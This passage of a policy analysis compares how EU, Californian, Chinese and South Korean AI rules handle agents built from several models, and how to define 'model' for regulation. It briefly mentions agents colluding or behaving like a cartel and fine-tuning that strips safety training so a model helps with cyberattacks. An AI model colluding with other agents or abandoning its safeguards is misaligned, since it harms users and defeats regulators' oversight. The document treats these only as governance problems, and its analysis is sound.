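Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent each passed their tests, but when they negotiate with each other they repeatedly misread offers and place the same order dozens of times. Article 72(2) of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but these two agents are probably not high-risk. Even if they were, each provider would only have to examine its own agent's interactions and might see only half of the exchange.

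The Commission's draft rule on linked systems does not solve this, because it groups agents only when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Nugteren points out that it does not cover collective risks that arise between separately controlled agents when no single arrangement has such a purpose.

The Code of Practice comes closer to covering risks from interactions between agents. It lists collusion and poor coordination among the tendencies that providers of models with systemic risk must consider in their evaluations. But testing one model alone cannot reveal behaviour that appears only when it interacts with another. The Code also mentions measures for safer ecosystems of agents, such as ways for agents to identify themselves, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code does not require providers to adopt them.

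Other laws cover some of these cases. Nugteren accepts that competition law may be the better response to agents that behave like a cartel, and contract law can determine who pays for the duplicate orders. Neither requires the companies to test their agents together beforehand.

If an interaction causes a serious incident, the reports may also be incomplete, because each provider can describe only what is in its own logs. Finding the cause is hard even with the logs, according to research by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that Nugteren cites. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the exact step in only 14.2%.

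### An office agent built on two models

Suppose a start-up sells an office agent that reads email, drafts documents, books travel and pays invoices. It sends difficult requests to model A and routine ones to model B:

- **Model A** took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Its developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and offers the model only through an API.
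- **Model B** took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its developer has published the weights under a free and open-source licence and does not charge for them. The start-up runs B on its own servers with a small adapter trained on office documents.

The agent keeps notes about each customer and uses another company's payment tool. The start-up's materials consistently exclude recruitment and every other high-risk use. For China, we assume that the developers of both models have completed filing and that anyone can sign up for the agent.

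| Duty | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A's developer tests A for systemic risks, including in comparable scaffolds | A's developer follows its own published framework | Both developers test content for filing, and the start-up probably does so for its modified version of B |
| Security | A's developer protects A's weights | A's developer follows the security plan in its framework | Companies that run networks or hold data protect them under general laws |
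| Monitoring and reporting | A's developer monitors A and reports serious incidents | A's developer reports critical safety incidents | The start-up deals with illegal content, and network operators keep logs and report network incidents |
| Attaches to nobody | Testing the whole agent, protecting the adapter, monitoring the agent's notes for drift | The same, plus monitoring A after release unless its developer has promised to | Testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring the notes for drift that produces no illegal content |

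The table covers the AI Act, SB 53 and China's rules on AI, networks and data. In the EU, data protection law would also require the start-up and its customers to protect personal data. That could include the agent's notes, and the adapter if personal data can be extracted from it.

B's developer has almost no duties in the EU or California, because B is below both thresholds. B's licence also exempts the developer from the EU's documentation duties for GPAI models. The start-up has to follow the AI Act's transparency rules and bans, but it does not have to test the agent before selling it.

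Suppose the agent stores a false bank account number from a fraudulent email and later uses it to pay a large invoice. Under the AI Act, nobody has to report the loss if the router sent both tasks to B. If it sent them to A, the start-up still has no duty to report, but A's developer may have one if the harm to property was serious and it learns that its model was involved. A routing rule that the start-up wrote to save money can therefore determine whether anyone has to tell a regulator. SB 53 would not require a report in either case, because the loss is far below its threshold for catastrophic harm. In China, the duty to report would depend on whether the fraud counted as a network security incident.

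The EU result changes if the start-up drops its exclusions and advertises the agent for "any office task". Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the agent would be high-risk because office tasks include recruitment. From December 2027, the start-up would have to manage its risks, test and monitor the whole agent, and report serious incidents. A's developer would have to give the start-up the information it needed to comply, but B's developer would probably be exempt, so the start-up would have to test B itself to get that information.

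The start-up's customers would be deployers, with lighter duties. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, but the Act is much less clear about whether deployers must carry out the oversight. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so the start-up could tell them to have a person review every rejected applicant. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty covers complex oversight mechanisms, but a simple review step should be easier to enforce.

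Advertising the agent for recruitment would not give the start-up any new duties under SB 53 or China's filing rules.

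## Would different definitions close the gaps?

Better definitions would close some of the gaps, but most proposals would still leave the start-up's office agent untested. Of the six main proposals, only a compute threshold for AI systems could by itself require the start-up to assess the whole agent, but it might also cover almost every product built on a frontier model. The other five mainly clarify or extend the duties of companies that train or modify models.

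### A narrow definition with explicit additions

Sun and colleagues want laws to use "AI model" as engineers do, to mean trained parameters and their architecture. If a law needs to cover more than that, they want legislators to write a separate provision instead of broadening the term. For example, a law about AI's effects on society may need to cover recommendation systems that contain no clearly identifiable model. If no technical term fits, legislators could coin one.

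The European Commission could adopt this definition in its guidelines without amending the AI Act. Its AI Office is preparing guidelines on modified systems and responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and could include the definition in them. The definition suits weight security particularly well because a thief would copy the parameters.

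Its weakness is that it assigns no duties. The office agent's router, notes and payment tool would be more clearly outside the model, but nobody would have to test them. Legislators would still have to foresee the risk and write a rule for it, such as a duty to test any agent that can make payments. However, finding and filling a gap in a list of duties is easier than settling a dispute over a word. The EU's Code of Practice already works this way, because it requires tests with tools and scaffolds without calling a scaffold part of the model.

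Sun and colleagues say legal definitions should not depend on a particular technology, but the definition they propose fits only neural networks. They therefore also offer a broader one, in which a model makes inferences and forms "the reasoning or knowledge core of an AI system". If the technology changes, regulators could use the broader definition to update the narrow one.

### Letting each provider declare the boundary

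In a May 2025 white paper, Ze Shen Chin and Koen Holtman proposed that the provider of a new model state in its documentation exactly where the model ends. Sun and colleagues, who include Chin, recommend something similar. A regulator that asked for "the model" would then know in advance whether the provider counted a trained filter as part of it.

The problem is that the provider has an interest in what counts as part of the model. Model A's developer could include a filter, test it together with the weights and never show what the weights can do alone. It could also exclude an adapter to keep the adapter out of the security plan. The appliedAI Institute describes a similar risk for systems, where a company may do more than the law requires if it draws the boundary too broadly, or less if it draws it too narrowly.

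The declaration could affect other companies too. The law firm Freshfields suggested that a modified model might count as new if the change alters the technical specifications in the model's documentation. The vaguer those specifications are, the less likely a change is to alter them.

These problems shrink if everything a company releases must fall within at least one of the boundaries it draws. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests such a rule for "model specs", documents that describe how a model should behave. A developer could divide its products however it liked, as long as each one had an up-to-date spec. A law could apply the same rule to safety tests, and specify that weights, architecture and adapters are always part of the model.

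This would work for a company that controls all the parts of its product, but it would not help much with the office agent, whose parts come from several companies, most of which have no duty to test what they declare.

### Treating changed behaviour as a new model

The EU's one-third criterion measures how much compute a modification used. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) explores an alternative in which evaluators would compare the model's behaviour before and after the modification. A large enough difference could make it a new model. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position.

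Their preferred method gives each version a capability profile. Evaluators set tasks of known difficulty and estimate the model's level in four broad domains, one of which is quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between the original levels C and the new levels C′ is the sum of the changes, ignoring their direction:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|.

If the levels go from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (5, 5.4, 5, 5.8), the distance is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Evaluators could instead use only the largest change, 0.8, but Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up.

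That property could help with a problem in the current rules. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission's guidelines do not say whether small modifications accumulate towards the one-third threshold. Suppose the behavioural threshold is 1, and three companies in turn each improve the same model by 0.5. No single step exceeds the threshold, but the total distance from the original is 1.5. A law would have to require evaluators to compare each version with the original. Even then, the third company would become the model's provider although the other two had made most of the changes.

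Another method compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The measure, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

A score of 1 means the versions always choose the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65.3%. If the versions actually agree on 90% of questions, the score is

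(0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71.

The two methods can give opposite results. A modified model might answer every easy question as before and also solve much harder ones. Its answers would look similar overall, but its capability profile would show a large improvement.

### Why a behavioural threshold is hard to set

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a threshold for either method. They say there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so the choice is one of policy. Even an unmodified model can vary from run to run, so the law would have to allow some difference. CAPA scores also depend heavily on which questions the evaluators choose. To set a sensible threshold, a regulator would need to know how many modified models each option would catch, and the researchers did not have that information.

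Testing every modified model could also be burdensome, so a regulator might look for a measurement that is easier to take and predicts the change in behaviour. The study outlines an experiment in which researchers would compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and check whether the number of bits predicts the change in capability profile. One formula is unlikely to work for every modification, partly because adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one.

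A more serious objection is that capability profiles can miss the most dangerous changes. If someone removes a model's safety training, its abilities may stay the same while it becomes more likely to use them for harm. The profiles could also miss a model that has improved at only a few tasks, such as finding software flaws. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's "propensities (and hence risk)" can change even if its capabilities don't, and suggest adding a profile of propensities in future work.

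Regulators would not have to wait for that, because they could test the original model and the modified version with the same dangerous requests. If the original refuses 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack and the modified version refuses 5%, the exact threshold hardly matters. Behavioural tests are therefore more promising for catching dangerous fine-tuning than for deciding in general whether two models are the same.

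Hacker and Holweg would sort modifications by type instead of measuring them. According to Sun and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg class system prompts as insubstantial and jailbreaking as substantial. Fine-tuning can be either, so the hardest cases would still require judgement.

None of this covers the scaffold. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better prompts, tools or stored memories as changes to the model. The start-up might have to test its adapter, but it could add a new payment tool without testing anything.

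### Adding capability to compute

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares capability criteria with compute thresholds. President Biden's executive order used both. Its broad definition covered models that showed, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threatened security, even if the models had safeguards. Reporting duties depended on the order's compute threshold until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed criteria. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was lower, at 10^23 operations.

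The words "easily modified" are valuable because they can cover a dangerous skill that someone could add with cheap fine-tuning. A definition with these words could cover model B despite its low training compute. It is less clear whether giving a model tools would count as modifying it.

Capabilities are harder to measure than compute, and evaluators can usually measure them only after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. This is a strong objection to using capability as the only trigger.

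If a compute threshold determines who has to test and the results determine what else they must do, a developer above the threshold could not avoid its duties by not testing. The EU already combines the two kinds of criteria, through its compute presumption and its power to designate other models.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already use revenue to decide which developers have most of the duties, but only after a company has started training a model above the compute threshold.

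A spending test would cover models that the compute threshold misses. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini did better than many frontier models at maths and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047. Regulating the developer could also reduce risks that do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a training method, or an insider might sabotage safety systems. Two of a developer's models could also be dangerous together, for example if one is a skilled agent but knows nothing about biological weapons, and the other is weaker but has that knowledge.

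The law would not have to define what counts as a new model either if companies reported at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found in any model or system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with bank regulation. A failure inside a bank can quickly make its products unsafe, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

The main objection is that small firms can build capable agents. The start-up almost certainly spends far less than $1 billion, so it would have no duties under this law however dangerous its agent became. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar problem, the spread of dangerous capabilities to models well behind the frontier. They reply that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules. If only a few smaller firms posed a particular danger, a separate law could cover them.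 If dangerous capabilities spread more widely, they admit they have no "very good answer", though they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient.

That reply justifies special rules for the largest developers, but it does not close the gap for agents. The spending test would also treat identical weights differently depending on who published them. A technology giant would have duties for model B if it had published it, but a university with a small budget would not.

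Companies might also try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. This is a smaller problem, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and an attempt would be easy to notice when so few firms work at the frontier.

### Moving the threshold to systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies a compute threshold to systems. Article 32 covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a figure set by decree, currently 10^26 FLOP. The decree's criteria also include how advanced and how risky the system is.

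AI businesses must identify, assess and reduce such a system's risks throughout its life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must also report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act's definition of an AI business includes companies that build products on someone else's AI. On a literal reading, the start-up could therefore have to assess its whole agent, because model A alone puts the agent over the threshold.

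The Act does not specify whether to add up the compute of several models. Howard's proposal for SB 1047 would have done so. A product that used 20 different models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would then have a total of

20 × (6 × 10^24) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Adding up compute has limits, however, because the total for a team of 100 agents running on copies of one small model would include that model's training only once. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a team is necessarily safer than a single large model.

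The threshold could also cover too much. An app that uses model A only to correct spelling exceeds it by as much as an agent that pays invoices. The decree's condition about risk can exclude the spelling app, and the start-up could rely on the developer's tests of model A and assess only what it had added. But then the judgement about risk would mostly determine which products are covered, and the compute figure would do little to separate dangerous products from harmless ones.

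Article 32 does not mention the theft of model weights. Enforcement is also fairly weak. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (about $20,000).

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Capability evaluation | Weight security | Monitoring after release | Effect on the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
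| Narrow definition | Clear object, but scaffolds need a separate rule | Good fit | Needs a separate rule | No new duty by itself |
| Declared boundary | Useful if filters cannot hide what the weights can do | Needs a legal minimum | Little effect | Clearer documents, but no test of the whole |
| Behavioural change | Could require new tests after fine-tuning | Could extend to dangerous adapters | Detects changed weights, but not changed notes | Start-up may have to test its adapter |
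| Capability criteria | Closest to the danger | Too late as the only trigger | Could add duties after release | Model B covered if it is dangerous |
| Developer's spending | Covers all of a large developer's models | Can include secret methods and insiders | Covers the developer's own products | Start-up not covered |
| Threshold on systems | Can cover the whole agent | Not addressed in South Korea's Article 32 | Can cover the whole agent | Start-up may have to assess it |

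### Easy tests and accurate tests

A company can check in advance whether its compute or spending will cross a legal threshold, and a court can apply that threshold without understanding neural networks. But neither figure shows whether a model is dangerous. Tests of capability and behaviour measure the risk more directly, but they cost more, are easier to dispute and can't be run until there is a model to test.

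A test that is easy to apply can also stop reflecting the risk. In the 1990s, US export controls defined supercomputers by how many operations they could theoretically perform per second. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, ordinary computers improved so fast that the government had to keep raising the limit. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

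An agency can usually update a definition faster than a legislature. In the US, such updates became legally riskier in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that federal courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress could still expressly authorise an agency to define "frontier model". But if Congress let the agency adjust only the compute threshold, the agency might be unable to switch to a better measure.

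The same paper considers a category of models whose risks regulators do not yet understand. The category would update itself, because a model would leave it once regulators understood the model well enough. US chemicals law makes a similar distinction between new substances and those already on an official list. Such a category would closely match the idea of a frontier, but someone would have to decide when a model was familiar enough to leave it, which is much harder than adding up FLOP.

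How accurate a law needs to be also depends on the duty it imposes. Weight security has to begin before training ends, so it needs a trigger that a company can check in advance, even if that trigger is crude. The same trigger can start evaluation, and the results can then determine what the developer must do next.

Monitoring depends less on finding the right threshold, because the evidence is spread across several companies. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that agents fit neither the high-risk category nor the GPAI model category, and that much of their risk depends on how companies deploy them. It says one company may need primary responsibility before release, but calls for all of them to cooperate and share information more afterwards. If the office agent paid a fraudulent invoice, a duty to share information could require the start-up to tell the developer of whichever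 model it had used, without anyone first having to decide where the model ended and the rest of the agent began.
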